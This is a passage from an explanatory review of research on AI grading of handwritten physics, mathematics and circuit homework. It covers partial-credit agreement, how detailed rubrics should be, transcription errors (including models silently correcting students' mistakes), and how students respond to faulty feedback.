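Pathak and colleagues tested partial credit on a much larger scale, with 520 handwritten submissions by 416 students from two stages of the Indian Physics Olympiad and a university examination in quantum mechanics. One examiner had marked each question and a second had checked the mark. GPT-5.5 marked all the submissions without seeing the official marks. It had the official solutions and rubrics, which covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and errors carried forward. The prompt also included an instruction not to penalise a carried-forward error repeatedly.

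After the first round, the researchers studied the disagreements, rewrote the rubrics for three questions, and instructed the model to work page by page and record where the evidence for each mark appeared. GPT-5.5 then marked all the submissions again without access to its earlier marks.

The model's total marks agreed well with the official ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round. In both rounds, its top five students at the final selection camp were the same five that the examiners had chosen for the national team. Agreement was weaker on individual parts of questions, where the model gave exactly the official mark on 63% of the 7,058 parts in the first round and 70% in the second. On parts where the examiners had given partial credit, it matched their mark exactly on only 24.6% in the first round and 32.8% in the second.

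The model usually identified partly correct answers but had difficulty determining how much credit to give them. In the second round, it gave partial credit to 86% of the answers that had received it from the examiners. When both gave partial credit, their marks differed by 0.72 points on average. Nobody independently marked the submissions a second time, so it is unknown how often another examiner would have given the same partial mark.

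GPT-5.5 also gave higher marks on average than the examiners did on every type of question. The table shows the average difference as a percentage of the points available.

| Type of question | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning in words | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| Derivation | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Numerical answer | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Diagram | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Experimental data and graphs | 3.3 | 4.4 |

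Pathak and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave points for plausible symbols, text or diagrams that the examiners considered worthless, and sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer despite serious errors in the reasoning. They also found that the model could recognise an earlier error but apply the carry-forward rule differently from the examiner. They do not report how often this happened.

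One of the rewritten rubrics was for a 3-point question that asked for a diagram and a mathematical description of a step in a quantum search algorithm. Under the original rubric, the marker had to "determine an appropriate point allocation" for incomplete answers. The new one listed four items worth half a point each and one worth a full point. Exact agreement on this question rose from 15% to 45%, and agreement to within half a point rose from 35% to 80%. The researchers wrote the new rubric after studying disagreements on the same students' answers, so a rubric written before marking begins might help less.

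### How detailed a rubric should be

Even if listing five items works better than asking for an appropriate allocation, a longer list may not be better still. The usual evidence for this is an early experiment at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) describes giving GPT-4 a 22-item rubric for one problem. The model often left items out or awarded more points than an item was worth, so the software had to repeat the request. For the rest of the exam, the researchers instead asked for one mark for each part of a problem.

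The detailed rubric was unworkable, but it did not make the total marks less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in one set of marks that a straight-line relationship with the other set explains. *R*² was 0.58 when the model marked each item, 0.56 when it marked each part, and 0.43 when it gave a single mark for the whole problem. When giving a single mark, the model sometimes failed to add up its own points.

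Even when marking item by item, the model could reach the right total with wrong marks for individual items. For one student, its average total over ten runs was 11.5 points, which matched the teaching assistants' total to one decimal place. But it gave 0.92 of a point for an energy balance that the assistants considered worth nothing, and took points off elsewhere for steps they had accepted, so the student's feedback would have been wrong.

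Two years later, *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to mark the same exam with 95 criteria, and the total marks were much closer to the assistants'. Software checked that every criterion appeared exactly once and calculated the total, so the model could no longer drop an item unnoticed or add up wrongly. The prompt included an instruction to give credit for consistent follow-through. The result shows that a long list of criteria is no longer a practical obstacle, but not that 95 criteria are better than 20, because the model, the rubric and the way the model read the students' work had all changed.

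The 2026 criteria were also simpler to apply, although the rubric was more detailed overall. In 2024, the model could give any fraction of an item's points, and many items had the instruction to award "less points for minor errors". In 2026, the model gave either all of a criterion's points or none.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. In its tests, Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, sorted short science answers into two categories with 76% accuracy and into five with 57%. Some of this drop is expected, since more categories leave more ways to be wrong, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The model most often confused "correct" with "partially correct". This is a reason to avoid many levels within one criterion, but not to avoid many criteria.

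A better objection to long lists is that the steps of a solution depend on one another. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph. Some model graders still gave points for the later steps, although the theorem was meaningless for that graph. By contrast, the later step of the student who found 36 watts is still valid, because *P* = *i*²*R* holds for 3 amperes as well as for 2. A detailed rubric therefore needs to specify which criteria depend on earlier ones, and whether a wrong value cancels the later points or only a wrong setup does.

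According to the chemistry study, it is impractical for a rubric to cover every contingency in an exam with several hundred students. More detail may also add little when a question has a definite answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that marks became inflated without a rubric, but that nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. For multi-step homework, a reasonable level of detail is one yes-or-no criterion for each step that the teacher would give a point for.

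### Errors and policies

When a grader and a teacher disagree about partial credit, the grader has made an error only if the rubric settles the question. It is an error to give credit for a step that isn't on the page, or to deny that 36 watts follows from 3 amperes when the rubric allows follow-through. If the rubric doesn't mention follow-through, marks of 1 and 3 are both defensible, and the teacher has to choose between them.

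Much of the disagreement between models and human markers in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is probably due to errors by the models. The study tested four models on 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. A second person marked 50 of the answers with the same rubric, gave exactly the same mark as the first on 82% of them, and never differed by 2 points or more. Gemini 3 Pro matched the human mark on 38% of all 224 answers and was at least 2 points off on 64. In 26 of those 64, the largest group, the disagreement was about how serious a mistake was. Here the model often gave follow-through credit for reasoning that was not in the answer, while the human markers followed the rubric strictly. People could evidently apply this rubric consistently, although the two markers may have shared some conventions that it did not state.

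At the olympiad, by contrast, replacing one vague instruction tripled exact agreement on that question, so part of the disagreement there came from a decision nobody had written down. The instructors differed mainly in strictness on the three mid-level answers to the stone problem. That may also have been a matter of policy, but three answers are too few to tell. Kortemeyer notes that separating the two for the ETH Zurich exam would require people to re-mark the work independently and settle the disputed cases.

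German examination law makes a similar distinction. An examiner may not count the same error twice, but may decide how much weight to give an error that follows from an earlier one, according to *SoK*, Nagl's (2026) review of how to grade written law exams. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that researchers had tested on such errors.

A homework rubric should therefore specify how much credit a correct step earns when it starts from a wrong value, and when that credit does not apply. It should also specify which steps students may skip and what a right answer earns if the reasoning is unsound. The markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* gave zero to solutions that forced the correct final value out of flawed steps. For the battery question, this instruction would be enough: "If the power follows from the student's own current, give full credit for the last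 two points, unless that current is zero."

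## Reading handwriting and diagrams

Students do much of their circuit and calculus homework on paper, so a grader has to read the page before it can mark it. Chen and colleagues removed this problem from the circuit benchmark by proofreading every transcription. Nobody does that in ordinary use, where the software usually follows one of two designs.

Some systems first use a vision model, or a tool such as Mathpix, to turn the handwriting into text and describe any drawings in words. A language model then grades the text. The teacher can inspect the transcription, but the language model never receives the original page, so it can't recover anything lost in transcription.

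Other systems give the page image directly to the grading model, along with the rubric and often the reference solution. Schaus and Ronval did this in the Belgian entrance examination, using a cropped image of each answer. The model then works from the drawing itself instead of a description. But unless the model also writes out what it read, a teacher can't easily tell whether a wrong mark came from misreading the page or misjudging the work.

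### From a misread symbol to a lost mark

In one piece of circuit homework, a student wrote a voltage equation beginning −15 + 4*i*₁, and a model transcribed it as −5 + 4*i*₁. If the circuit has a 15-volt source, a grader working only from the text will deduct marks and tell the student to check the source voltage, because it cannot detect that the transcription introduced the error.

Layout causes similar trouble. In the Irvine calculus project, Yu and colleagues judged about 88% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcriptions good enough for grading. On a harder set of 171 solutions, most failures came from layout, especially cramped fractions within fractions, where the model could not identify which terms belonged under the main bar. The model also sometimes transcribed crossed-out work or dropped valid symbols next to it.

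The model was especially likely to misread the final answer because students wrote it in a separate box, away from the working that the model used to interpret unclear symbols. It could therefore transcribe a whole solution correctly and then misread the answer. Yu and colleagues told the grader to overlook such a discrepancy if the working clearly supported the right value. This would also excuse a student who copied the answer wrongly, but that seems a minor drawback.

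### Reading errors in circuit homework

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, the most detailed study of how reading errors affect marks, collected 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 students to 62 textbook problems in spring 2025. Experts produced checked transcriptions of 513 of the solutions, including descriptions of the drawings. The study sorted the models' reading errors into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example |
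|---|---|
| Symbols and characters | An angle of 84.37° becomes 89.37° |
| Structure and notation | (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/16) becomes 8/(8 + 16), which halves its value |
| Diagrams | A current through a 20-kilohm resistor moves to an 8-kilohm one |
| Text and logic | A condition for *t* < 0 becomes one for *t* > 0 |

Six models transcribed the 513 solutions, and GPT-5.1 graded each transcription using the problem, the reference solution and a rubric. The researchers compared its marks with an expert's at three levels. Binary agreement requires only that the two agree on whether the solution contains a mistake. Type agreement requires them to report the same types of mistake, such as a wrong equation or a missing unit. Point agreement also requires the same deduction for each type. If the expert deducts 0.1 for an equation error and 0.2 for a method error, and GPT-5.1 deducts 0.1 and 0.3 for the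 same errors, they agree at the first two levels but not the third.

A graduate teaching assistant also marked the original pages. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Source of the text | Solutions with a reading error | Reading errors that changed the grading | Binary agreement | Type agreement | Point agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | – | 89.5 | 78.4 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6 | 7.6 | 87.9 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
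| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 14.7 | 85.6 | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7 | 16.7 | 80.9 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.9 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 18.1 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| None (graduate assistant) | – | – | 83.6 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model at reading the solutions, made errors in 37.62% of them, but only 7.60% of its errors (about 24 of roughly 313) changed the grading. Many of the others were in parts of the page that the rubric did not cover, such as a sketch in a question graded only on equations. Across the models, about a fifth of the errors in symbols changed the grading, compared with generally less than a tenth of those in diagrams or text. If the rubric gave points for the diagram, errors in reading it would presumably change the grading more often.

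With Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions, GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert more often than the graduate assistant did on whether a solution contained any mistake (87.9% against 83.6%). It agreed less often on the type of mistake (78.2% against 82.5%) and on the number of points to deduct (74.3% against 81.3%). From the easiest of these three tests to the strictest, the model's agreement fell by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the assistant.

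Hidden reading errors explain very little of this gap, although the paper emphasises how many there are. When GPT-5.1 graded from the experts' transcriptions, its point agreement was still only 74.5%, almost the same as with Gemini 3 Pro's, so the remaining difference of about 7 percentage points from the assistant must come from the grading. Reading errors matter much more when the transcribing model is weaker. When GPT-5.1 also did the transcribing, point agreement was 12.5 percentage points lower than with the experts' transcriptions.

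For comparison with these figures, a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the expert about 72% of the time at every level, because about 72% of the students' solutions were correct. GPT-5.1 did worse than this on points with five of the six readers. This suggests that these systems took marks off a good deal of correct work, although approving everything would be useless to students who had made a mistake.

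The ranking of the readers may slightly favour Google's models, because the experts made their transcriptions by correcting drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same model then compared each reader's text with the experts'. In a check on three other companies' models, Gemini found 91% of the errors that an expert had marked.

### The regrading step

The researchers then tried to catch reading errors before they affected students. They summarised the errors in the first 513 solutions and included the summary in a prompt asking GPT-5.1 to look for similar errors in the other 821, which came from different students. GPT-5.1 checked only solutions that had lost points in the first round, and it rated its confidence in each suspected error. If its confidence was low, a teaching assistant graded the solution. Otherwise GPT-5.1 graded it again and was told to ignore anything flagged as a reading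 error.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reader, this procedure sent 3.3% of the solutions to a person, and point agreement rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. With GPT-5.1 as the reader, it sent 4.4% to a person, and agreement rose from 66.9% to 75.8%. The gain with GPT-5.1 amounts to about 73 solutions, but only about 36 went to a person, so at least half of the gain came from the automatic regrading.

Some of the gain may come from leniency. About 72% of these solutions were also correct, so approving all of them would have scored about 72%. Both systems started below that and could have improved just by withdrawing deductions. Leniency can't explain the whole gain, though, since both ended above 72%.

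Checking only solutions that have lost points saves a lot of work and targets the most common failure, where a misreading makes correct work look wrong. But it can miss misreadings that make wrong work look right, because those solutions may not have lost any points.

### Mistakes that disappear in transcription

If a student writes 37 × 9 = 533, a model transcribing the page may write the correct product, 333, instead. The grader then receives a true equation and has no reason to deduct points.

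Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, measured how often this happens. They assembled false equations from handwritten digits, with one digit wrong in each, and had models transcribe 300 of them three times. Because any reader will sometimes confuse a 5 with a 3, they also estimated how many corrections each model's ordinary misreadings would produce by chance.

GPT-6 Luna wrote the correct equation in 31 of the 900 readings, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11, compared with 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 10, compared with 2.9 expected, which is too few to show a clear effect. Ten open models made such corrections at rates between 0.9% and 8.0%, and nine of them were clearly above chance.

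The models seem to correct a handwritten digit when the surrounding arithmetic points to a different one. About half of the open models' corrections changed digits that the same model had read correctly every time when the operator and equals sign were missing, so illegible handwriting was not the main cause. The models also copied typed versions of the false equations almost perfectly.

These equations were short and clean, so the percentages are not estimates for real homework. On photographs of 232 worked solutions containing a deliberately wrong number, the open models replaced it with the correct value in 7% to 32% of readings. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could not calculate the usual chance estimate for these pages, but chance is an unlikely explanation because a different value, equally far from the one on the page, appeared only 3 times across all ten models.

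One of the published errors from the circuit homework appears to be of the same kind. A student combining two 8-millihenry inductors in parallel wrote 1/(8 mH + 8 mH) = 4 mH. The answer is right but the formula is wrong, and the model transcribed it as the correct formula, 1/(1/8 mH + 1/8 mH).

All ten open models made fewer corrections when told to copy exactly what was on the page, but the rate was still as high as 6.2%. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini not to correct mistakes, and it still did so in under 2% of their samples. It sometimes wrote an entire solution when an answer box was blank. Printing "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes reduced this.

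Removing the context would be worse. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had models read each symbol separately, the models made far fewer corrections, but their accuracy on true equations fell by at least 24 percentage points. Context also seems to partly explain why GPT-4.1-mini acceptably transcribed 84% of the 171 harder calculus solutions, compared with 55% for Mathpix, which tries to transcribe literally. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues recommend including the problem in the transcription prompt, though Kortemeyer warns that this can bias the transcription towards the expected solution. Both are probably right, because including the problem helps a model read messy but correct work and also makes it more likely to overlook a mistake.

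A fair test of whether models can read student work has to include wrong answers. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* reports that models graded fully correct handwritten solutions with almost no error, and concludes that handwriting is not the main limitation. But a model that assumed every page contained the expected answer would also have graded those solutions perfectly. The study's preliminary finding that models did better with images than with Mathpix transcriptions, particularly for force diagrams, is more useful for deciding which to give a model.

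Overall scores can also hide the problem. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a benchmark of about 77,000 handwriting images, warns that a model can produce fluent text while leaving out symbols, correcting students' mistakes or adding material that isn't on the page. A teacher could check for this by taking some wrong answers, including any that received full marks, and comparing their transcriptions with the original pages.

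### Reading and grading in a single call

A grader can combine the two designs by having one model transcribe and grade the page in the same reply. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues built such a grader for PrairieLearn, an open-source platform for online homework and exams, and describe it in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026). They chose a single call because their earlier work had found it more accurate than separate steps. The prompt contained the problem, the rubric and, if the instructor had supplied one, a reference solution.

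The researchers tested the model on 600 photographed submissions from two courses at the University of Illinois. Three of the five questions came from an extra-credit activity that students did in groups during numerical methods lectures. The other two came from supervised dynamics midterms. Instructors had marked every submission, and the researchers compared the model's decision on each rubric item with the instructor's.

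| Question | Submissions | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture activity 1 | 55 | 95% | 87% | 96% |
| Lecture activity 2 | 69 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Lecture activity 3 | 122 | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Midterm 1 | 242 | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Midterm 2 | 112 | 92% | 88% | 93% |

Levine and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items, and that 87% of its errors came from misreading the students' work. Both figures appear to be simple averages across the five questions. But most of the errors were on the midterms, where misreading caused 71% and 75% of errors, so it caused about three-quarters of all errors.

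Blurred and rotated photographs caused many of the misreadings. In the worst cases, the model reported text that was not on the page; for one rotated photograph, it reported a correct answer that the student had not written. Gemini 3 Flash selected rubric items that the instructors had not selected about two and a half times as often as it missed items they had selected. This raises concern about giving a model the reference solution while it reads, although the study did not test whether leaving it out would help.

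These results seem to conflict with those from the circuit homework, where the best reader's errors hardly affected the marks. The rubrics probably explain part of the difference. PrairieLearn's grader had to decide only whether each item applied, while the circuit grader also had to match the size of each deduction, so it had more ways to go wrong after reading the page correctly. Photo quality may matter too. Students could preview and crop their images, but the cameras used for the midterms still produced some blurred ones. Levine and colleagues suggest letting students preview the transcription so they can correct misreadings before losing marks.

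### One examination and three generations of systems

Early grading systems were weakest at reading diagrams. Those that transcribed homework before grading it had to put drawings into words, and could easily leave out an important line. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025) found that even models that could read images struggled with 150 drawings by American elementary school pupils, though they interpreted pupils' handwritten arithmetic fairly well.

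The best record of what has changed since then is Kortemeyer's November 2026 comparison of three systems on the ETH Zurich thermodynamics exam discussed earlier. It used the work of 252 students who took the exam in January 2024 and compared the systems' marks with those of the teaching assistants. The exam had 18 parts, and the students' answers filled 3,041 pages.

The system published in 2024 used Mathpix to transcribe the handwriting and GPT-4V to describe the drawings, and an older version of GPT-4 graded the resulting text. In the 2025 system, GPT-4o transcribed the pages and described the diagrams in German, and GPT-4 Turbo did the grading. The 2026 system had no transcription step and gave GPT-6 Astra each student's complete examination as a PDF and a second PDF containing the questions, worked solutions and rubric.

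Kortemeyer compared the marks by fitting a straight line:

predicted AI mark = *a* + *b* × human mark

The offset, *a*, is the AI mark that the line predicts for work to which the assistants gave zero. The slope, *b*, is how much the predicted AI mark rises for each extra point from the assistants. *R*² measures how closely the actual marks follow the line. If *A* is a student's AI mark, *Â* is the mark predicted by the line and *Ā* is the average AI mark, then

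*R*² = 1 − Σ(*A* − *Â*)² / Σ(*A* − *Ā*)².

When a line is fitted to the grader's marks against the human marks, *R*² is 1 if every mark lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts the grader's marks no better than their average does. Perfect agreement requires an offset of 0, a slope of 1 and an *R*² of 1. A high *R*² alone is not enough, because a grader that always gave half the human mark would have an *R*² of 1 but a slope of 0.5.

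| Part of the examination | System | Offset (points) | Slope | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation (2.5 points) | 2024 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.356 |
| | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.364 |
| | 2026 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.888 |
| Hand-drawn diagram (8 points) | 2024 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| | 2025 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.081 |
| | 2026 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.803 |
| Numerical calculation (5.5 points) | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.143 |
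| | 2025 | −1.05 | 0.76 | 0.170 |
| | 2026 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.743 |

For the diagram, students had to sketch how temperature and entropy change as air passes through an aircraft engine. The 2024 system's marks were almost unrelated to the quality of the sketch. A line fitted to its marks predicts 1.7 points for a drawing the assistants considered worthless and 2.2 for a perfect one. For the 2026 system, the predictions are 0.5 and 7.6.

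*R*² for the whole examination rose from 0.459 with the 2024 system to 0.937 with the 2026 system. The 2025 system scored between 0.434 and 0.475, depending on the version of its rubric. The 2026 system's slope was 0.997 and its offset was 1.85 points out of 69.5, so its marks were slightly generous at every level. These figures include all its marks, but it recommended human review for some parts, and only 62.8% of the scoring decisions were accepted without review.

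The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the model, the form of the input and the rubric all changed at once, so the comparison can't show what caused it. Kortemeyer considers it plausible that giving the model the original drawings helped. Testing this would require having GPT-6 Astra grade twice with the same rubric, once from the original pages and once from a transcription.

The remaining disagreement also varies with the quality of the answer. On the numerical calculation, the 2026 line predicts 1.1 points for work the assistants gave zero, and 5.4 out of 5.5 for work they gave full marks. The system's scores therefore exceeded the assistants' most on the weakest answers, although some of those extra points may have been deserved.

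## Errors that mislead students

A grading error can lower a student's mark, leave the student believing something false, or both. The harm depends partly on whether anyone notices the error, which varies among four kinds of error. Two of the four can occur without changing the mark.

| Error | What the student would come to believe | Could the student notice? | Would comparing marks reveal it? |
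|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The mistake is correct | Rarely, because nothing prompts a second look | Yes, if the human marker deducted points |
| False rejection | A correct answer or method is wrong | Often, if the student is confident or can see the reference solution | Yes |
| Invented error | A sound step needs correcting | Sometimes, by looking for the mistake in the work | Only if the grader deducted points for it |
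| Right mark, wrong explanation | A false reason for being right or wrong | Only by knowing the subject or checking elsewhere | No |

Students can catch an invented error most easily when it concerns something on the page. The student whose electricity price GPT-4o wrongly flagged as incorrect could check it against the question, and a student who loses marks over a misread digit can point to the digit. A wrong explanation of a concept is much harder to catch, and a correct mark beside it makes it more believable.

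*PyEvalAI* (2025) gives some idea of how often an AI grader gets the score right but the feedback wrong, or the reverse. Tutors checked the grader's score and feedback on 277 pieces of work from a numerics course. They left both unchanged in 160 cases, corrected only the feedback in 22, only the score in 24, and both in 71. So 12% of the correct scores came with feedback that needed fixing. Checking only the scores would have missed 22 of the 117 faulty reports.

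### A mock examination in statistics

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) gives the most detailed count of such errors, based on GPT-4's feedback to students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. In January 2024, 70 students took the previous year's exam as practice. For each of the 38 tasks, GPT-4 received the question, the correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, and wrote a message to the student.

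Of the 2,389 messages, 167 (7%) contained at least one error, and only 13 of the 38 tasks had none. A student who worked through the whole examination would have received two or three faulty messages on average. GPT-4 made errors in about 11% of its messages about wrong answers but in less than 3% of those about correct ones, so the students who most needed an explanation were also more likely to receive a faulty one.

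Two faults produced 64 of the 167 errors. In one task, GPT-4 took quartiles from a table for earlier questions instead of the new table the examination had since introduced. In another, it mistook a variable recording whether a household had any children for the number of children. Suppose that variable has a coefficient of −200 in a model of holiday spending. Households with children then spend 200 euros less than those without, but a student who believed GPT-4 would conclude that each child reduces spending by 200 euros.

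Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into those that students would probably notice and those that they probably would not. The noticeable ones are mostly technical. Ten students received feedback from GPT-4 that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the answer was 30 cents, and GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish when the question was about cats and dogs. These errors may frustrate or distract students, but should seldom teach them anything false. The errors that students would probably miss are fluent but wrong or misleading explanations, which the researchers describe as introducing false ideas "silently". Eight messages, for example, confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not.

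This division is the researchers' own judgement. They did not ask students to look for errors, and do not report how many errors belong to each group. They class ignoring a task's data as a noticeable mistake, but a student who is unsure how to find a quartile might not realise that the numbers came from the wrong table. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents who had used the platform rated the feedback as useful, which suggests that the errors did not bother these students much or that the students did not notice them.

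The 7% could be too low or too high. One researcher read every message, and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. But they counted anything that might confuse a beginner, including single wrong words. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

### What learners do with wrong feedback

The simplest way to test whether students notice grading errors is to plant some. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* with students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and a simple program, not a language model, marked each explanation right or wrong. The researchers rigged four of the problems so that two were always marked right and two always wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students saw model answers after every problem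 and later tried a slightly altered version of each one.

The analysis covers 36 students who did this in an online survey and 29 who did it in an interview. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer to the altered problem.

| First answer | Grader's verdict | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right (false acceptance) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
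| Right | Right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong (false rejection) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

Few students noticed a false acceptance, where the grader marks a wrong answer right. In the survey, students had an estimated 20% chance of recognising that their answer was wrong after a false acceptance, compared with 75% when the grader marked it wrong. They spent less time on the feedback after a false acceptance, but that explains only part of the difference. Some interviewees read the model answers and decided that their own wrong answer was similar. In 60% of the wrong answers that followed a false acceptance, students repeated their original mistake or made more.

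Li and colleagues conclude that false acceptances harm learning more than false rejections do, and advise teachers to reduce false acceptances first. In their interviews, false rejections had no clear effect, possibly because students had to explain aloud why they thought they were right. Their survey, which was closer to ordinary homework, supports the advice less clearly. In the survey, a false rejection lowered the chance of a later correct answer by 31 percentage points, and a false acceptance lowered it by 21. But the survey contained only 19 false rejections, and the damage was mostly to wording. Across the interviews and survey, 23 wrong answers followed a false rejection, and in 22 of them the student still understood the code. One interviewee, for instance, concluded that writing "from list x" was unnecessary, although the course required it. The advice therefore seems sound for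 a course that mainly aims to teach understanding.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can generate arguments for their errors. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had an online textbook, access to search engines, a button for reporting errors and a small payment for using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. Participants solved these problems while using the chatbot, so the gap shows that they followed its errors, but not how long they kept believing them.

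In a randomised trial reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback in which none, half or all of the messages contained errors, and a fourth received no feedback. Learners improved more than the no-feedback group when all the feedback was accurate and, surprisingly, also when every message contained errors. The researchers suggest that learners who received only faulty feedback noticed that something was wrong and thought harder. These learners did spend more time on the problems and report more confusion.

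The paper does not report a significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. That group is the closest to real use, though still far from it. Students have little reason to suspect a grader that is nearly always right, so the trial's results are not reassuring about a grader with a 7% error rate.

### Are errors in homework the most harmful?

Feedback errors arguably matter most in ordinary homework. Students act on feedback, and those who are struggling depend on it most and are least able to check it. Homework is also rarely marked twice or appealed, so an error the student misses will probably go unnoticed. Errors in examinations may have more serious consequences, but more people look for them.

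Students act on only some of the feedback they receive. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, followed 13,037 students who received AI comments on learning resources they had written. When students only received the comments, the estimated chance that they took one up was 14.1%. It rose to 26.2% when the software made them select suggestions and judge their relevance. Suggestions for improving work are easier to ignore than a statement that an answer is wrong, so corrections to homework may influence students more.

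Students can also ignore an explanation and still believe the verdict. In the autograder survey, students spent a median of 4 seconds on the feedback when the grader had correctly marked their answer right, and 9 seconds when it had correctly marked it wrong. *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (2022) describes an older system that told students which objectives their code had met. When it was wrong, some students kept incorrect code or spent extra time getting back on track. The claim that errors mislead students therefore holds better for verdicts than for long explanations, which many students may never read.

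Evidence is mixed on whether struggling students are least able to check feedback. In the autograder survey, lower-performing students noticed 28% of false acceptances, while higher-performing students noticed 18%. False acceptances reduced later success from 45% to 19% among higher performers and from 24% to 11% among lower performers, a larger drop for the higher performers in percentage points but a relative drop of more than half for both groups. The lower performers were students who expected a B or C in a course where about two-thirds of participants expected an A, so the study included few students who were really struggling. One struggling student, who got every problem wrong, accepted the grader's verdicts by default.

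Most of the other studies support the claim. In the trial by Steinbach and colleagues, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. In the chatbot experiment, errors lowered scores more for people with less prior knowledge. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), Yi, Xie and colleagues gave some of 318 university students access to GPT while they learned Python or game theory. Of the 158 who had access while learning game theory, 47 mostly copied its answers and only 24 mostly found and corrected its errors. Students who knew more beforehand were more likely to try the problem first, check GPT's answer or correct it.

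The difference may come from what students have to check. The autograder showed correct model answers beside its wrong verdict, so a student only had to doubt the verdict enough to check it against them, and weaker students may have been more doubtful. But a student needs to know the subject to recognize a wrong explanation. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students had trouble judging whether GPT-4 Turbo's comments on code were correct unless both the comment and the code were simple. Many who succeeded ran the code, which a student cannot do with a handwritten derivation.

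None of these studies counted how often students contest homework marks, but the evidence suggests that they contest only some errors. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* notes that students don't usually complain about points they didn't deserve, so false acceptances would go undetected. Students do look out for false rejections, and *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021) found that they overestimated how often a grader with about 90% accuracy marked correct answers wrong.

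Students may also be more willing to challenge a machine than a teacher. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher reports that students dispute the tool's marks much sooner than they would dispute the teacher's own, and that a few have got points back this way. This is only one teacher's experience, and *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found no consistent difference in how computer science students reacted to mistakes by tutors presented as human and by tutors presented as AI.

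A student who challenges a grade depends on the teacher's review, which may favour the AI's score. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment in which teachers reviewed student work that already had a score. They were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh score if they believed AI had given it. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the AI label increased the resulting unfairness by 22%, but made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

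The argument is therefore strongest for false acceptances and convincing wrong explanations, which students seldom detect and have little reason to dispute, and weaker for false rejections. It shows only that grading errors in homework are likely to go uncorrected, and an uncorrected error in a practice exercise may still do less harm than one in a final examination.

### Compared with human feedback, or none

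People also give wrong feedback, and Alsaiari and colleagues note that university teachers' comments are often late, generic or too thin to help with a revision. The Munich course offered no individual feedback from a person, so Herklotz and colleagues compare the model's errors with getting no feedback. A student in that position may well be better off with 32 sound messages and two faulty ones, provided the faulty ones don't concern something the rest of the course depends on.

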